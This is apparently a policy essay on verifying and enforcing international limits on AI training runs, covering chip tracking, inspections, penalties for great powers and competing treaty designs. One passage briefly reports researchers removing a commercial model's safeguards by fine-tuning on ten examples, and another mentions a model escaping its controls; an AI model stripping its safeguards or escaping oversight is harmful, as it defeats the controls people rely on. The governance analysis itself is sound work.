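A location check relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 1,500 km from the server. The method is crude, but it would show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore had not gone to Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

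On-chip reporting is further off. The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Programs that monitor power use and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against someone trying to evade detection. Until better sensors exist, inspectors would have to work inside the data centres. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off, at great cost to the owner.

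Keeping track of declared chips is manageable while the limit is high. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly moves 2,900 elsewhere for a banned run. Inspectors would need to check about 100 chips at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, according to the formula nuclear inspectors use for cans of plutonium. If the limit were so low that 107 chips were enough for a banned run, they would have to check about 2,800, and if 13 were enough, more than 20,000.

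Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips are the hardest problem. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more. But even on the day the agreement began, a banned run would need only about 2,900 chips, so a cheat could use a site that satellites might miss.

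Sales records can show who owns most of the leading AI chips, but not all of them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a cheat would need only a few thousand chips.

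That makes insiders an important source of information about violations. The MIRI draft would cancel any contract that stops an employee from reporting a violation, and would protect both the employee and their family. Defectors exposed the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, but a defector may take years to come forward. A training run takes months, so the model would already exist by then.

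### Reasons to join

Belfield proposes access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. A country could import them only if an international agency had certified its rules for AI companies. This is a better offer than the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology, because far more governments want AI chips than ever wanted a reactor. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries. In 30 of those countries, the data centres offered the type of chip that AI needs.

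The offer loses value once a country has the chips. Barnett therefore suggests selling small buyers fewer chips and renting them computing power in large data centres instead. Renting keeps the chips where inspectors can find them, and a provider can stop the service if a customer breaks the rules. It also makes the arrangement more coercive, because a customer can lose computing power that it already relies on.

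China needs a different offer, since the United States already withholds the best chips from it. Washington would have to relax its export controls, and Beijing would have to believe that Washington would not reimpose them. Chinese leaders have reason to doubt this after the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018, and they have an alternative in their own chip industry. American chips will become a weaker inducement the longer the two governments wait.

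### Penalties for a great power

The United States and China both have a veto, so a penalty for either has to work without the Security Council.

| Penalty | What the United States would have to do | What China would have to do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips | Keep Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea on its side | Stop its own companies from supplying the violator | Installed chips keep working |
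| Suspending the agreement in return | Resume large training runs if China cheats | Resume them if the United States cheats | It restarts the race |
| Sanctions | Accept losses in trade with China, or punish an ally | The same, in reverse | Either can veto UN sanctions |
| Threatened strikes | Risk war with a nuclear power, or bomb a weaker state | The same | They cannot destroy copies of a model |

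Cutting off the supply of chips would hurt a country over years, but a banned training run might take 100 days. The cutoff would work better against a country that is still building its data centres than against one that has finished them.

Reciprocal suspension is the most credible threat, because a government that saw its rival racing ahead would want to race too, and it could do so without a vote or a court ruling. The threat deters a government that values the limit more than a head start, but not one that expects to win the race. It does nothing to stop a third country from cheating unless the two powers are prepared to give up their own agreement in response.

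Barnett thinks enforcement might sometimes require military force. He accepts that leaders may be unwilling to commit to this, but expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would also act against others. This is plausible if the target is a small state. But if the United States or China struck a data centre in the other's territory, it could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent. Each would know that the other knew this, so a threat of force would in practice apply only to countries that cannot retaliate.

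None of these penalties takes away the gain from cheating, because a violator could keep a copy of the model. The loss therefore has to exceed the gain by the larger of the two margins in the deterrence calculation. If a violator has a 50% chance of being caught, and other governments punish half the violators they catch, the loss must be more than four times the gain. A government that expects its model to bring lasting supremacy will not consider the loss from any penalty to be that large.

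Catching a run before it finishes is much more useful, because the government concerned can stop it before there is a model to argue about. If inspectors visit every month and have a 50% chance of noticing the run each time, they will miss a 100-day run on all three visits only one time in eight.

A designer could also build the penalty into the chips. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip whose licence expires drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed. If the licence needed regular approval from both powers, either could halt the other's data centres without a vote. The technology is still at the research stage, and few governments would give a rival that power. Scher and colleagues mention the simpler option of putting the largest data centres in third countries that could seize them. The American consultants of 1946 had a similar idea for atomic plants.

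### What monitoring would ask of firms and people

At first the burden of compliance would fall on a few rich companies. Under the MIRI draft, they would register every large cluster, update each entry at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. They would also show inspectors their code and training data. A company with billions in revenue can afford this, although it would worry about exposing trade secrets.

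As the limit drops, inspectors would have to monitor more sites and more people. One estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use as much. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong in any case.

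A treaty can prevent that drift by setting a floor. The body could lower the limit on its own authority to, say, clusters of 100 chips, but every member would have to ratify anything lower. Parliaments would then have to choose openly between more surveillance and more risk, rather than have a technical panel choose for them. The six questions about authoritarian design suggest other safeguards. A company that loses permission to train should get reasons and a quick appeal to people who did not make the decision, and a researcher should be able to challenge monitoring in a national court.

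### Does restricting access concentrate power?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects to restrictions for a different reason. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Most other countries can't train a leading model, so they depend on models that anyone can download and adapt. If governments restrict these, he argues, poorer countries will have to rent models from a few foreign companies, and other users will turn to smugglers or unsupervised providers. Restricting open models may also fail to remove the danger, because closed models can be made unsafe too. Researchers stripped the safeguards from a closed commercial model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

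Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more, but this will persuade only those who expect superintelligence. A less speculative reply is that a ceiling on training restrains the leaders most. Brazil was not close to training a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it could keep using existing open models. Gomes's objection is stronger against controls on who may buy chips, because these can leave a country permanently dependent.

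His own solution is to release models openly and put the safeguards in the hardware. That would spread the benefits more widely, but it relies on the on-chip mechanisms, which are still at the research stage. Older chips would lack them, and no one could recall a dangerous model released in the meantime. Until the hardware is ready, the body could guarantee poorer members a share of supervised computing power. If they had half the votes on how to divide it, as they do in the Montreal Protocol's fund, they would depend less on the goodwill of two governments.

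### Three designs compared

A central authority would conduct inspections and vote on penalties. Under a US-China agreement, each side would watch the other and decide for itself how to respond. Under the most modest design, governments would agree on safety standards and report serious incidents to one another, but would not limit training.

| | Central authority with penalties | US-China agreement policed by each side | Shared standards with incident reporting |
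|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Restrains all members, if both powers stay in | Restrains the two leaders; others may catch up | Hardly restrains anyone |
| Cheating | Best access, but penalties against a great power are doubtful | Strong motives to watch, and a believable threat to resume training | Relies on honest reports |
| Accidents | Inspectors may spot danger early, but companies may hide mistakes | A direct channel can prevent a misunderstanding | Best, if reporting is safe |
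| Misuse by small groups | Can limit future models worldwide | Little reach outside the two countries | Spreads warnings and good practice; each state does the policing |
| Centralised coercion | A great deal | None | None |
| Who lacks a say | States and firms without a vote or an appeal | Every other country | People harmed by a government that ignores the standards |

The central authority looks strongest in the table, but much of that strength depends on the United States and China letting it act against them. If they would allow that, they could probably keep a bilateral agreement too. Its advantage over a bilateral agreement is with third countries, which have more reason to accept a limit from a body they belong to than from two rival powers. It also puts the most power in one place, so it needs courts and appeals that the other designs could partly do without.

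The bilateral agreement suits current conditions because two countries have most of the computing power. It could work despite deep distrust, as the superpowers' missile treaties did, but only for as long as both sides wanted it. Barnett warns that a war between the two would make an agreement impossible, and that if power spreads to more countries, two governments may no longer be able to get the others to follow.

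Incident reporting, unlike the other two, depends on people volunteering bad news. Nuclear operators admit problems to their peers partly because the reports stay private. Disclosure can also bring penalties, as when many countries restricted travel from South Africa after it announced the Omicron variant. An office that collects accident reports should therefore be separate from any office that punishes violations. Otherwise a company whose model has escaped its controls may delay reporting it in the hope that nobody notices.

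No design does much to stop a small group from misusing a model that is already public, because limits on training come too late. Governments would do better to restrict access to the other things the group still needs, for instance by having DNA synthesis companies screen customers' orders.

Governments need not choose between the designs, because they could build them in stages. Barnett ranks the obstacles to control by how hard they are to undo. Governments could still create missing penalties later, but it is difficult to gather up chips once they have spread, and almost impossible to undo a better training method or recall a released model. That is a reason to start with a chip registry and inspections of large data centres, even if governments still disagree about who should punish whom. The registry would create a security risk, because an attacker who obtained it could use the chip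 locations to choose targets.
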